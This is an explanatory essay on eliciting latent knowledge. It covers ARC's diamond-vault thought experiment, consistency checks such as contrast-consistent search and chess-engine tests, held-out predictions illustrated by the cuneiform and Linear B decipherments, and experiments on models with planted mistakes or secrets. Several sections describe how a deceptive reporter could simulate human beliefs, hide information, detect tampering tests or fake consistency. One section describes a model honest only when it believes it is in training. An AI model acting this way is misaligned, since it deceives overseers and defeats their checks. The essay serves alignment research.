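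The natural fix is to reward answers that carry useful information, for example by training a second AI to reconstruct the predictor's activations from them. But a reporter could hide the information in its choice of words. Limiting it to a few fixed answers, and requiring them to be consistent, prevents this. The reporter may still be able to hide information in its answers about facts that people can't determine, such as what is happening on the far side of the moon. Whether anyone has tampered with the camera in the vault is also such a fact, so the reporter might use the one answer people care about to encode information about something else.

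Another proposal is to penalise a translator whose answers change abruptly between similar scenarios. Imagine a series of thefts in which the robber's screen goes up in one second, then half a second, then a quarter, until on the tenth theft it is too fast for the camera. The direct translator gives almost the same answers for the ninth and tenth thefts, while the simulator switches from "stolen" to "safe". The penalty could catch this switch, but only if the training method had a way to tell which scenarios are similar. Comparing the predictor's activations may not work, since it might store its beliefs as something like sentences, where inserting "not" barely changes the text but describes a very different world.

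Some entrants suggested looking for a model of human beliefs inside the reporter. ARC answered that training could produce a scrambled simulator. Cryptographers think it plausible that people can rewrite a program so that its code reveals nothing beyond its inputs and outputs, and much weaker scrambling would defeat these proposals. A checker may therefore not be able to spot the simulation by reading a translation.

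One prize-winning idea was to change the predictor's state until the reporter changes an answer, rerun the rest of the predictor, and ask people whether the reporter's other answers still make sense. A bad reporter could pass this test by checking one fixed part of the predictor for signs of interference. If it found any, it would identify from that part which answer the experimenters had tried to change and simulate what a person would say in that imaginary situation.

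ARC also saw little promise in training many reporters and trusting those that agree. If training tends to produce simulators, most of the reporters will be simulators, and they will agree with one another.

### Whether honest translation is the natural thing to learn

These counterexamples all concern what training *could* find, but in practice it may tend to find the direct translator. Christiano and colleagues find this plausible at first sight, because the predictor already has to understand the scenario, and the most natural way to answer a question may be to put that understanding into words. Christiano gave perhaps a 50% chance that some method works even in the worst case.

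*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (Harris, Corra and colleagues, 2026) collects the evidence that a translator might learn to tell the truth instead of predicting human answers. Neural networks tend to fit simple rules before complicated ones. If a model already has a concept of truth, "give the true answer" may be a simpler rule than "give the answer this rater would give, including the rater's mistakes". This fits experiments by Burns and colleagues (2023), in which strong models trained on labels from weaker ones corrected some of the errors. The strong models recovered more of the truth when they had first trained on unlabeled material related to the task, which may have made the relevant concepts more prominent.

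However, the strong models also copied some of the errors. Harris and colleagues argue that systematic errors often follow a simple rule. If raters like people who agree with them, for example, the rule "agree with the user" explains many of their labels.

They tested a remedy on Qwen2.5-7B, a small language model. It saw a one-digit addition problem and a user's answer, and had to say whether the answer was correct. The researchers rewarded it for approving wrong answers, by an amount that varied with how "suggestible" the imaginary evaluator was. In some runs, the prompt stated how suggestible the evaluator was. They then told the trained model that its evaluator was not suggestible at all, a setting that never came up in training. It approved 21.6% of wrong answers, against 47.9% for a model trained without the statements. The model learned to respond to the statements in six of the nine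 runs that included them, and stayed about as agreeable as the original model in the other three.

ARC had considered a similar proposal in 2022. People would label data with increasingly careful judgements, tag each label with the level of care behind it, and ask the model to extrapolate to perfect care. ARC objected that a model might learn what labels people produce at each level and behave badly at a level nobody has reached. In the addition test, the new setting was just outside the range used in training, and it concerned a bias that the researchers had built in and could name. Extrapolating from real evaluators to one who can detect a theft that leaves no trace would go much further beyond the training data.

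In *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) tested something closer to the 2021 baseline. They used labels from an easy task (comparing the sizes of numbers) to train *probes*, simple classifiers that read a model's activations, to recognise true statements on harder tasks. They also tested methods that use no labels. Many of these did well on school mathematics problems under ideal conditions.

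The methods did worse when the data contained a feature more prominent than truth. Most of them sorted political claims by political leaning, even though the prompt asked about truth. They were often at least as confident about value claims, which have no agreed answer, as about mathematics. None of the methods was reliable across the researchers' three challenges, and the researchers warn that people who lack the right answers might not notice such a failure until it did serious damage. The experiments used Llama 3.1 models with 8 and 70 billion parameters and did not look for human simulators. But the results are evidence against the hope that a simple method will find truth by default, and "what people would say" could easily be another prominent feature.

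Many machine-learning researchers hope instead that a system that is honest early in training will stay honest, because small updates to an honest system are easier than a switch to dishonesty. Some of the 2022 entrants based a method on this idea, using a series of gradually stronger predictors and adapting the reporter from each one to the next. ARC's counterexample is a predictor that acquires a second way of representing the world, as if it had followed the Game of Life cell by cell and then began to use gliders as well. The reporter's existing translation does not cover the new representation. If learning to translate it is harder than simulating a person, the reporter may translate honestly from the old representation and simulate human beliefs for the new one.

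### ARC's change of approach

Friedl and colleagues have since proved part of this worry correct. In their running example, an AI system answers questions about the weather from a station's measurements. If the wind gauge jams and shows no wind on a windy day, and the developers grade answers against the same measurements, "no wind" earns full marks. More generally, developers can reward only what they can observe, so a system that predicts their verdict will always score well. Friedl and colleagues prove that no training strategy based on feedback and dependent only on behaviour is certain to produce an honest system, even if all the feedback in training is correct. The theorem does not estimate how often training goes wrong, and it does not cover methods that look inside the network.

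ARC now studies the internal workings of networks, though no longer mainly through reporters. *My Trip to the Alignment Research Center* (2025), a visitor's account, describes a shift over the previous year to the *matching sampling principle*. The claim is that, for any type of network, there is a way to estimate average behaviour from the network's internal workings that is at least as good as running the network on random samples. In *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, an ARC researcher explains the rule behind this work, which is never to assume that unexamined behaviour resembles examined behaviour. A checker who trusts a translation about hidden thefts because it was right about visible ones breaks that rule. The researcher says that ARC plans to watch structure form during training, partly because finished weights could be as unreadable as a scrambled program.

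He calls the difference between improving the world and making the user think it has improved "a real technical problem", one on which ARC has spent little time. A tool that could detect when an answer looks good for the wrong reasons would expose the human simulator. Nobody has yet managed to state mathematically what such a tool would do, and ARC has mostly set the idea aside while it works on explaining why models perform well.

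Christiano returned to lead ARC in August 2026. In *Returning to ARC*, he gives a 20–30% chance that existing alignment methods break down before AI is broadly superhuman. People might by then be unable to tell whether an AI assistant has found a real threat or is raising a false alarm. He proposes instead to explain mechanically why a model's answers are accurate in training and use the explanation to predict when they will stop being accurate, for instance because the model tells the truth only when it believes it is in training.

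The plan depends on explanations being not much harder to find than the behaviour they explain. Mathematicians have usually managed to explain the surprising patterns they discover, but Christiano thinks this probably won't carry over to neural networks. He gives ARC about a 10% chance of reaching its most ambitious goals in time. If the approach is going to fail, he thinks there is a significant chance that ARC will find out within six to twelve months.

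## Consistency checks

A checker who doesn't know the right answers can still compare a reporter's answers with one another. If a reporter says that the diamond is in the vault and also that it is in a robber's pack, the checker can tell that at least one answer is wrong without knowing where the diamond is. A *consistency check* is a search for contradictions of this kind. It requires many answers and a rule that true answers would obey.

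*Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, 2023) describes the general form of a consistency check. Whenever some questions stand in a relation P, their true answers must stand in a relation Q, and people can verify both relations. The checker looks for questions that satisfy P but whose answers from the model violate Q. For example, a team can win the 2026 football World Cup only if it gets through the group stage. A forecaster who gives Argentina a 50% chance of winning and a 40% chance of getting through its group has therefore made a mistake, and people can tell before the tournament starts.

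In the vault, the rules might look like this:

| Kind of rule | What the checker expects |
|---|---|
| Logic | "Is the diamond in the vault?" and "Is the diamond missing from the vault?" get opposite answers |
| Probability | "The diamond is gone and the camera is compromised" is no more likely than "The diamond is gone" |
| Paraphrase | "Is the diamond on the pedestal?" and "Does the pedestal hold the diamond?" get the same answer |
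| Nearly identical situations | Two thefts that differ only in how fast a screen goes up get the same answer |

A reporter that breaks a rule of logic, probability or paraphrase has certainly made a mistake. Breaking the rule about nearly identical situations is weaker evidence of a mistake, because a tiny difference sometimes decides whether a theft succeeds.

Fluri and colleagues tried such rules on Leela Chess Zero, a program that plays chess far better than any person. It scores each position from −1 (a loss) to 1 (a win). People can't judge most of these scores, but they know that some changes to a position should not affect its score. If a player has only one legal move, making it cannot change who is winning, and rotating the board does not change the value of a position without pawns or castling.

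Rotating or reflecting the board moved Leela's score by more than 0.25 in 0.6% of 200,000 positions without pawns, and changed a player's estimated chance of winning by up to 69%. Giving Leela eight times as much search reduced the number of failures only by a factor of 3 to 6.6. A genetic algorithm that kept modifying positions to make the contradictions larger found up to nine times as many failures as random sampling. The language models of 2023 also gave contradictory answers frequently. For instance, GPT-3.5-turbo was sometimes more likely to grant a suspect bail if the suspect had committed more crimes.

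So people who could never beat Leela can prove that it is wrong about particular positions, although they can't tell which of the two scores is wrong. When the test is applied to a translation, the contradiction may come from the predictor rather than the reporter. A reporter that translated Leela's evaluations perfectly would reproduce its contradictions and fail, while one that gave a careful amateur's opinion could pass by scoring each position and its rotation the same. Demanding perfect consistency can therefore favour the human simulator when the predictor's own beliefs are inconsistent.

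### What a pass proves

In 1990, Manuel Blum, Michael Luby and Ronitt Rubinfeld published a consistency check with an exact mathematical guarantee. Suppose we want to know whether a program f that takes a string of bits and returns one bit is *linear*, which means that f(x) + f(y) = f(x + y) for every pair of strings x and y. Addition works position by position, with 1 + 1 = 0. Every linear function adds up the bits at some fixed set of positions.

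There are far too many pairs of long strings to test them all, so the tester draws x and y at random, runs the program to get f(x), f(y) and f(x + y), and checks that the first two add up to the third. The tester then repeats this with new pairs.

A linear function passes every round. If f differs from every linear function on at least 10% of inputs, it passes each round with probability at most 0.9, so its chance of passing 44 rounds is at most 0.9⁴⁴, or about 1%. The 44 rounds use only 132 values of f, even if the strings are thousands of bits long.

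The 0.9 figure comes from comparing f with each linear function L. Let c(L) be the share of inputs on which f and L agree, minus the share on which they disagree. The probability of passing a round is ½ + ½ Σ c(L)³, where the sum runs over all linear functions. The squares c(L)² add up to 1, so the sum of the cubes can't exceed the largest c(L). If f disagrees with every L on at least 10% of inputs, the largest c(L) is at most 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8, and the probability is at most ½ + 0.4 = 0.9.

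From these 132 values, the tester learns that f is probably close to some linear function, but not which one. With 3-bit inputs there are eight linear functions, since each bit is either included in the sum or left out. One adds the first and third bits, and another returns the first bit. For x = 101, y = 011 and their sum 110, the first function gives 0, 1 and 1, and the second gives 1, 0 and 1. Both would pass this round and every other round.

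Consistency cuts the 256 possible functions on 3-bit inputs to 8. To choose among the 8, the tester needs three independent values of f from some other source. For example, if f(100) = 1, f(010) = 0 and f(001) = 1, only the function that adds the first and third bits fits. Learning f(110) after f(100) and f(010) would add nothing, because it must equal the sum of those two values.

A reporter could likewise pass every consistency check and be wrong about the diamond, because people's beliefs mostly fit together and a good simulation of them would too. Mathematicians know exactly how many candidates pass the linearity test and how many facts would identify the right one, but we may not know either for a translation.

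### Contrast-consistent search

*Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye and colleagues, 2022) proposed contrast-consistent search (CCS), a method that looks for a model's knowledge without using any correct answers. Some researchers hoped that truth would be nearly the only thing in a network that satisfied the method's consistency rules.

They took yes-or-no questions such as "Are cats mammals?" and wrote out each one with the answer "Yes" and again with "No". They ran both versions through a language model and recorded its activations. To remove differences that came from the answer word rather than from truth, they subtracted the average activations of all the "Yes" versions from those of each "Yes" version, and did the same for "No". Then they trained a probe to turn the activations into a probability that the statement is true.

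If p₊ is the probability that the probe gives the "Yes" version and p₋ the probability it gives the "No" version, training minimises

(p₊ − (1 − p₋))² + min(p₊, p₋)².

The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. A probe could achieve that by outputting 0.5 for every input, so the second term rewards confidence. Probabilities of 0.9 and 0.2 give a loss of 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05, while 0.5 and 0.5 give 0.25.

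Averaged over five models and ten sets of questions, the CCS probe was right 71.2% of the time. The models' own answers, after a correction for favouring one option, were right 67.2% of the time, and a probe trained on the right answers reached 83.7%. The researchers also tried to mislead the models by putting wrongly answered questions at the start of the prompt. One model's own accuracy fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, but the accuracy of its CCS probe did not fall. Correctly answered questions had much the same effect on the models, so the unfamiliar format may have caused the drop, which makes the result weaker evidence of hidden knowledge.

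Even a successful CCS probe doesn't show which of its two sides is "true", because swapping true and false everywhere leaves it just as consistent. Burns and colleagues scored both labellings and kept the better one, which requires knowing the right answers. They suggested that statements joined by "and" could identify the true side without those answers. If two statements fall on opposite sides, one of them is false, so the statement joining them is also false, and the side it falls on must be the false one.

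*Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2023) proves that the ambiguity is far larger than a choice between two labels. For any yes-or-no property of the questions, such as whether a question has an even number of letters, a probe can give p₊ = 1 and p₋ = 0 when the question has the property, and p₊ = 0 and p₋ = 1 when it doesn't. The probabilities always add up to 1 and the smaller one is always 0, so the loss is zero. No probe can score better, even though this one's outputs don't depend on any facts about cats.

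They also showed how to convert any probe into a detector of any other property without changing its loss, when the loss is modified to treat yes and no symmetrically. The conversion replaces p₊ with 1 − p₊ and p₋ with 1 − p₋ wherever the probe's classification differs from the property.

The proofs show that such probes exist, but training may not find them, and a simple probe may be unable to represent them. Farquhar and colleagues therefore ran experiments, mainly on Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter language model. They asked whether film reviews were positive, and added the word "Banana" to a random half of the prompts and "Shed" to the others. The probes' accuracy on the reviews fell to chance, 50%. Many of the CCS probes, which differed only in their random starting values, learned to identify the added word perfectly.

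In a more realistic experiment, the prompt included the opinion of a character, Alice, on whether the review was positive or negative. CCS and the other label-free methods predicted Alice's opinion rather than the review's sentiment. The researchers acknowledge that the probes may instead have detected only whether the word in Alice's opinion matched the word in the answer.

That explanation doesn't work for a third experiment, in which Alice gave no opinion about the text in question. The prompt showed her sorting texts by topic and deliberately mislabelling the ones about companies because she disliked capitalism. Almost half of the CCS probes gave the wrong answers Alice would have given about companies, though the other methods mostly didn't.

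This resembles the human simulator. Farquhar and colleagues expect capable models to represent what many people and groups believe, since that helps predict text. Those beliefs would satisfy the same consistency rules as the model's own knowledge, so adding more rules might not help. Burns had suggested that a model would contain only a few truth-like features, and that people could check them to find the right one. Farquhar and colleagues doubt this, because the beliefs of every political group and famous person are useful for predicting text.

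Other researchers questioned whether the consistency rule contributed much to CCS's performance. Scott Emmons pointed out that a standard statistical method, which finds the direction in which the paired activations differ most and ignores consistency, did 97–98% as well as CCS in the 2022 results. *Comparing Optimization Targets for Contrast-Consistent Search* (2023) changed the objective and improved accuracy even though the probe's outputs clustered around 0.5, which makes it doubtful that the outputs are probabilities.

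If prominence explains the results, a probe finds truth only when truth is prominent. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) describes the subtraction step in CCS as removing the most prominent difference between the two versions, the words "Yes" and "No", and notes that the next most prominent difference may not be knowledge. Canavan and colleagues encountered the same weakness in 2026 with their political claims.

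### Strange correlations

General rules of logic don't separate a model's knowledge from its predictions of what somebody believes, but a rule aimed at the human simulator might. Christiano and colleagues designed one based on how the simulator works. The simulator takes a forecast of the footage from the predictor and an explanation of the footage from the human, and the two may be inconsistent.

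In their example, a robber will steal the diamond unless the vault stops the theft. In a certain range of scenarios, the vault has a 1% chance of stopping the robber and a 1% chance of tampering with the sensors to hide the theft, so the diamond looks safe about 2% of the time. Some action sequences have an innocent-looking property X, such as repeatedly reading the same place in memory. The predictor has learned that this can corrupt nearby memory and then the camera, so it puts the chance of tampering at 49% when X is present. People can notice X but don't know what it does, so they leave the chance at 1%. X doesn't change either estimate of the chance of stopping the robber.

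When X is present, a direct translator reports tampering in 49% of scenarios and a safe diamond in 1%. It treats the two events as independent, so it reports both in about 0.5% (0.49 × 0.01).

A human simulator starts from the predictor's forecast that the diamond will look safe in about 50% of scenarios with X. When the footage shows a theft, a person concludes that there was no tampering and that the diamond is gone. When the diamond looks safe, a person sees two explanations, tampering and a diamond that really is safe. Each seemed 1% likely beforehand, so the person now gives each a probability of about 50%. Across scenarios with X, the simulator reports tampering in 50% × 50% = 25% and a safe diamond in another 25%.

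The simulator hardly ever reports both events. Before seeing the footage, a person would put the chance of both at 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.01%, and the chance that the diamond looks safe at 1.99%. Once the diamond looks safe, the chance of both is 0.01% / 1.99%, or about 0.5%. The diamond looks safe in 50% of scenarios, so the simulator reports both in 0.25% of them. Christiano and colleagues give 0.5% for the simulator, although their footnote includes the factor of 50% when it derives the 25% for tampering. The correction strengthens their case, because two independent events with a probability of 25% each would coincide 6.25% of the time, 25 times as often as the simulator reports.

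In 10,000 scenarios with X, the rounded counts would be:

| Reporter | Tampering | Diamond safe | Both | Both, if independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct translator | 4,900 | 100 | 49 | 49 |
| Human simulator | 2,500 | 2,500 | 25 | 625 |

The simulator's two answers have a correlation of about −0.3, because a person who has found one explanation for the footage no longer needs the other. In the predictor's model, the two events are independent.

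To find this pattern, a checker asks four yes-or-no questions about each of many scenarios. The questions are whether X is present, whether there was tampering, whether the diamond is safe and whether it looks safe. The checker doesn't need to know what happened in any one scenario, only how often each of the sixteen possible combinations of answers occurs. If the diamond looks safe more often than people expected when X is present, a negative correlation between tampering and safety is evidence against the reporter. If it looks safe less often than they expected, a positive correlation is evidence against the reporter.

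The real events might also be correlated. For example, the vault might have enough resources to stop the robber or to tamper, but not both, in which case a direct translator would report a negative correlation too. Christiano and colleagues argue that the simulator's correlation would always be larger, but a checker with answers from only one reporter can't make that comparison. Noticing X may also take a lot of work.

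### Learning to look consistent

If training penalises the correlation, a bad reporter can learn to hide it. In a counterexample from Christiano and colleagues, the reporter first works out what a human simulator would say. It then looks for groups of properties, such as X, tampering and safety, on which the simulator's answers would be suspiciously correlated. It shifts its answers to offset the correlation, without changing what they imply about the footage. It repeats this until the advantage of hiding correlations exceeds the disadvantage of simulating a person.

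The reporter might overdo the correction and score better than an honest one, because the people's Bayes net contains systematic errors and true answers will sometimes look odd to them. Ideally, a direct translator would have the lowest penalty. Christiano and colleagues found this hard to arrange and had little idea whether the difficulty was fatal to such checks.

Hiding the correlations takes computation, so a penalty on computation time might favor passing the checks honestly. But most of the computation in the cheating strategy depends only on the human's Bayes net, so it doesn't increase as the predictor grows. The exception is finding out in which direction people are wrong about X, which seems to require running the huge predictor on several inputs.

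A model of intermediate size could avoid this. Suppose the human's net has N nodes, the intermediate model 2N and the predictor 10¹² × N. Where the intermediate model disagrees with the human's, the human is probably wrong, so the reporter can use it to find the direction of the human's errors. Running it a million times would involve 2 × 10⁶ × N nodes, 500,000 times fewer than the predictor has. A direct translator that has to look through much of the predictor would then be slower than this reporter.

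The general argument starts from the suspicion that some cheating strategy always exists. If none did, consistency checks alone would determine the truth, but people usually choose between consistent stories by other means, such as preferring simple theories that have worked before. The argument then adds that there are probably possible worlds in which a reporter can find the strategy quickly. Christiano and colleagues call this argument "very far from watertight". They only sketched the cheating strategy, and they say a proper refutation would have to specify the checks and the strategy precisely and confirm that the cheater gets a low loss. They think it quite possible that some consistency check would give the direct translator a large speed advantage.

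One reason for hope is that the reporter has no information about which scenarios the checker will compare. In the linearity test, a program that received x, y and x + y together could make up the first two answers and add them to get the third, but a program that receives one string at a time needs a single function that works for all of them. Complexity theorists have a stronger result about two provers who cannot communicate and who both answer questions from a computationally weak verifier. Because neither prover sees the other's questions, they need answers that stay consistent for every possible pair of questions, and finding such answers can take more than exponential time. The verifier can therefore check far harder claims than with a single prover. A reporter that handles each scenario separately may be in a similar position, though nobody has shown that lying consistently about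 the vault is that hard.

Christiano and colleagues also say that if they had to guard against a powerful AI system at short notice, they would train many reporters with different penalties and data, and treat a plan as dangerous if any of them reported tampering. A reporter that raises an alarm no person would have raised is probably doing something other than simulating people, so its alarm deserves attention even if most of the other reporters disagree. This stops working if training rewards reporters for raising alarms or for being different from one another.

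In 2021, Christiano and colleagues were most excited about asking *why* a reporter's answers are consistent with one another. Suppose that a diamond in the vault at ten minutes is usually still there at eleven minutes. The predictor may contain one neuron for each of these facts and a strong connection between them. A direct translator's answers would then agree because they reflect that connection, whereas a simulator's answers agree because it searches for a story that a person would find coherent. A checker who could trace the agreement to its source might distinguish the two even if their answers passed the same tests. They admitted that the idea was vague, and that they had no good account of what counts as a reason or of how to use one once it was found.

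## Held-out predictions

Consistency checks can narrow down the candidate translations, but choosing among the ones that remain requires information from outside the translator. In the linearity test, that information was three known values of f. The equivalent for a translation is a *held-out prediction*, an answer that the checker compares with a known truth that wasn't used to make the translation.

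The checker first fixes the translation so that nobody can adjust it later. Someone then picks cases whose answers neither the proposer nor the training process has seen, and the translator answers them. Someone reveals the correct answers and counts the errors only after that. If the proposer learns the result and tries again on the same cases, passing becomes weaker evidence, just as approval does when a search process keeps submitting mappings until some pass. Of 1,000 mappings that are each wrong on 1% of cases, about 49 would get all of the same 300 cases right by luck.

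### What 300 correct answers prove

If a mapping is wrong on a share p of all cases, a random sample of n cases contains no error with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. A mapping that is wrong on at least 1% of cases would therefore get through 300 cases without an error with probability at most 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 0.049. So 300 cases without an error give a 95% upper bound of about 1% on the error rate. A single error among the 300 raises the bound to about 1.6%. For n cases without an error the bound is roughly 3/n, so a bound of 0.1% takes about 3,000 cases and a bound of one in a million takes about 3 million.

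The bound applies only to cases drawn in the same way as the sample. Suppose that one in 10,000 of the vault's possible plans leads to a theft that leaves no trace. A human simulator gets all of those wrong and everything else right, so its error rate is 0.01% and it passes a test of 300 random plans 97% of the time. But the vault's planner searches perhaps a million plans for the one whose footage people will like best, and about 100 of those plans end in such a theft. If a rigged camera gives the cleanest footage, the planner will pick one of the 100, and the simulator will be wrong about the plan that the vault carries out.

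A direct translator and a human simulator both match the labels people ordinarily give, so drawing more cases labeled that way doesn't help tell them apart. Only cases where the checker would have given the wrong answer, and somebody can still establish the right one, separate the two. The checkers should therefore write down their own answers before the truth comes out. If they were right about 290 of 300 cases, only the other ten show whether the translator is merely repeating what they believe. A simulator of these checkers would get all ten wrong. A translator that gets all ten right is not simulating them, although it might be simulating someone better informed. Even with no errors in ten cases, the upper bound on its error rate for such cases is still 26%.

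Waiting can sometimes show whether a reporter's answer was right. In one of the vault stories, the robber's screen rips an hour after the theft, and everyone then learns what happened. But the predictor may have forecast the rip, and then a simulator that reads the forecast will also answer correctly. For the test to count, the checker has to keep that forecast from the reporter. Waiting also won't expose a careful robber whose screen never rips.

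A trusted operator who knows what really happened can supply other labels. But as Christiano and colleagues pointed out, training on these labels may produce a model that simulates someone who knows as much as the operator, and such a model could also pass a test on them.

### Two decipherments

People have judged translations that they could not have produced before, and two famous cases turned on texts that no one had yet read.

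In the 1850s, many scholars doubted that anyone could read Akkadian, the language of ancient Assyria, which scribes wrote in wedge-shaped signs called cuneiform. Edward Hincks and Henry Rawlinson had worked out a system for reading it in which one sign could stand for several syllables. Sceptics thought this would let a translator read almost anything into a text. William Fox Talbot, a pioneer of photography, saw that it would prove little if other scholars endorsed Rawlinson's translations after he published them, because doubters would attribute the agreement to Rawlinson's authority.

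According to *Inscription of Tiglath Pileser I*, the Royal Asiatic Society's record of the test, Talbot translated an early copy of a newly printed royal inscription and sent his translation to the Society in a sealed packet in March 1857. Rawlinson suggested that the Society also collect sealed translations of the same text from Hincks, Julius Oppert and Rawlinson himself, and the Society asked all three. In May, a committee that included the dean of St Paul's and the historian George Grote opened the packets. Hincks had found time to translate 28 of the 54 paragraphs, and Oppert 21.

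The committee found remarkable agreement, both in the general sense and in many individual words. One examiner, H. H. Wilson, compared three translators' readings of a list of 39 countries and found at most three names that really differed. The translators also plainly disagreed in places. In an account of the king's hunting, Rawlinson translated a word as wild buffaloes, Hincks translated it as wild elephants, and Talbot left it untranslated. In another passage, Rawlinson had 300 fugitive heretics where Hincks had 300 fugitive female slaves.

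The matching names are weaker evidence than they seem. Wilson noted that the translators had partly adopted the same sign values from Rawlinson and Hincks, and people who share a table of values will spell names alike even if the table is wrong. Another examiner pointed out that the scribes wrote numbers with special signs, not phonetically, so matching numbers are little evidence that the translators read the syllables correctly. Agreement on the meaning of whole passages is stronger evidence. A wrong table would have turned the text into gibberish, and four people forcing a meaning onto gibberish would probably have translated it differently.

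Several features made the test strong. The translators worked without contacting each other, on a text that, as Talbot noted, changed subject abruptly and was full of specific facts. Before anyone compared the versions, the translators often marked passages they were unsure of, and their versions often differed in those passages. The committee judged only whether the versions agreed, so its members did not need to know cuneiform. Torres Torres, of the Autonomous University of Madrid, dates the Society's official acceptance of the decipherment to 29 May 1857.

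Still, nobody in 1857 could confirm the true meaning. The translations were tested only against each other, so a mistake that all four scholars shared would have gone unnoticed. ARC raised the same objection to trusting many reporters just because they agree.

The decipherment of Linear B could be right or wrong regardless of what its decipherers believed. Linear B is a script on clay tablets from Bronze Age Crete and mainland Greece, and Michael Ventris, an English architect, concluded in 1952 that it recorded an early form of Greek. That November, he and his collaborator Chadwick finished an article that gave sound values for 65 signs, as Chadwick recounts in *The Decipherment of Linear B* (1970). Critics worried that the spelling rules, which left out many consonants and wrote l and r with the same signs, made it too easy to find Greek words. Under these rules, the sign *ka* could represent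 about seventy syllables.

Meanwhile, the archaeologist Carl Blegen had dug up more tablets at Pylos, in southern Greece. No one had examined them carefully until he began work on them in the spring of 1953 and tried Ventris's values on a tablet with drawings of pots. The words matched the drawings:

| Drawing | Word beside it | Meaning as Greek |
|---|---|---|
| Two cauldrons on three legs | ti-ri-po-de | two tripods |
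| Vessel with four handles | qe-to-ro-we | four-eared |
| Vessel with three handles | ti-ri-jo-we | three-eared |
| Vessel with no handles | a-no-we | earless |

Greeks called the handle of a pot an "ear". The element *qe-to-ro* is an older form of the Greek word for "four", related to the Latin *quattuor*.

A rough calculation shows why the loose spelling doesn't explain this. If a wrong table assigned 65 values at random, a given three-sign word would come out as *ti-ri-po* about once in 270,000 tries. Even if Blegen had accepted a thousand other readings as equally good under the loose rules, the chance for that word would be about one in 270. The same table would also have to produce "four" beside the four-handled pot and "no" beside the pot without handles.

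Ventris had fixed the values before anyone read the tablet, and someone else applied them. Anyone who could count legs and handles could check the result without knowing Greek grammar. Ernst Sittig, who had been working on a rival decipherment, wrote that the new inscription removed all doubt. It also convinced Emmett Bennett, an American expert who had wavered for months.

Scholars could not agree on the tablet's full descriptions of the tripods, and one word is in the form for two objects although the number beside it is 1. Chadwick attributed the mismatch to a scribe's error, and he had clear examples of such errors elsewhere, but a decipherer who used that excuse freely could explain away any failure.

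In 1955, Chadwick had a second success with an unread text. In a museum storeroom on Crete, he found a fragment showing half a horse's head that fitted a tablet on display with two rows of horse-like animals. The fragment supplied the missing words at the start of the rows, *i-qo* (horses) and *o-no* (asses). The find shook the doubts of the museum's director, who had been sceptical of the decipherment.

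A. J. Beattie, a professor of Greek at Edinburgh, was not persuaded. He asked how anyone could know that the words that made good sense were not the ones Ventris had used to set the values. Chadwick replied with a puzzle in which an unknown text contains six words, XYZ, ZYX, XY, ZY, XYYZ and YZZ. If XYZ is GOD, the others must be DOG, GO, DO, GOOD and ODD, and a wrong guess would turn them into nonsense. Whichever word the solver starts from, the other five test the guess. This is a good answer when words share many signs. Beattie's objection doesn't apply to the tripod tablet, because Ventris had not seen it when he set the values.

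The decipherments show that people can judge a translation with confidence if it predicts facts that they can see. But the concepts were human ones, such as pots, horses and kings, and nobody had selected the tablets to mislead a reader. People could also check some words against the drawings beside them, which they could not do for a translation about a theft that leaves no trace.

### Models with planted facts

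When there is no independent evidence to check a translation against, experimenters can build a model that holds a fact they already know. They train the model so that it uses the fact or can state it, but its ordinary answers are wrong or evasive. Then they test whether a translator recovers the fact without being told it.

In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) made 96 "quirky" models by training eight existing language models, with up to 12 billion parameters, on each of twelve sets of yes-or-no questions. The models learned to answer correctly if the prompt mentioned "Alice" and to make a systematic mistake if it mentioned "Bob". In the addition problems, for example, Bob approves a sum only if its first digit is one too high, so he accepts 31 + 48 = 89 and rejects 79.

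The researchers then trained probes on the models' activations, using only Alice's easiest questions, and tested them on Bob's hardest. For addition, the harder questions had larger numbers. The test combines the two difficulties a checker faces, since the labels cover only easy cases and the model's own answers are no longer reliably true in the hard ones. A probe that had learned "what the model is about to say" would match Alice's answers in training and Bob's in the test.

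Each probe's score is the chance that it ranks a random true statement above a random false one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. On Bob's hard questions, a probe trained to copy Bob scored 0.53 on average, and a probe trained on the truth for Alice's hard questions scored 0.87. The best probe trained only on Alice's easy questions scored 0.79, which recovers about 75% of the difference between those two scores.

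The result varied a lot with the subject. The best method recovered 92% of the difference for questions about which hemisphere a city is in, but 40% for science questions. Probes on a network's middle layers mostly tracked the truth, but some on later layers copied the model's eventual answer, right or wrong. Mallen and colleagues therefore used the earliest layer on which a probe came close to its best score on data like its training data. A checker could apply this rule without knowing the answers to any hard questions. But the researchers adopted it partly because their own results had shown that middle layers generalised better, so the 75% is not fully held out.

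CCS, the label-free method that looks for consistent answers, rarely copied Bob but recovered only 54% of the difference. Training it on all the questions, including the hard ones, lowered that to 15%. This is evidence against the idea that a label-free method could simply learn from the cases nobody can label.

They also tried a more modest use of the activations. They trained a detector on the normal pattern of probe outputs for Alice's easy questions, and it flagged departures from that pattern. It distinguished Bob's hard questions from Alice's hard questions with a score of up to 0.95. The detector doesn't reveal the right answer, but it could warn a checker that a model is operating outside the conditions under which the translation passed its test.

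The experiment favoured the probes in one respect, because the training had taught the models the correct answers under Alice's name. Canavan and colleagues' probes lacked this advantage and were unreliable when the data contained a feature more prominent than truth. Easy-to-hard generalisation therefore happens, but nobody can yet predict when.

Later researchers planted secrets in models instead of mistakes. Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability*, trained a model to play a version of the game Taboo, giving hints about a secret word without ever saying it. The word did not appear in the training data or the prompt, so the model must have inferred it. The researchers recovered the word both by questioning the model and by examining its activations. One method, the logit lens, treats activations from the middle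 of the network as if they were its final output and shows which words they make most likely.

The same group made the task harder in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (2025). They trained three families of models to use a fact while denying that they knew it. Models in one family wrote replies that suited a female user but, when asked directly, claimed not to know the user's gender. The researchers scored each technique by whether it helped a second language model, acting as auditor, guess the secret. The most effective techniques did not need access to the activations. The researchers wrote the opening words of a reply, and the model revealed the secret as it continued.

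This was useful for auditing, but a secret that someone can elicit by changing the start of a sentence is a weak test of a translator that reads activations. The secrets were also facts that people have words for, an advantage that people guarding the vault would lack. Planting a fact may also leave traces that ordinary training would not.

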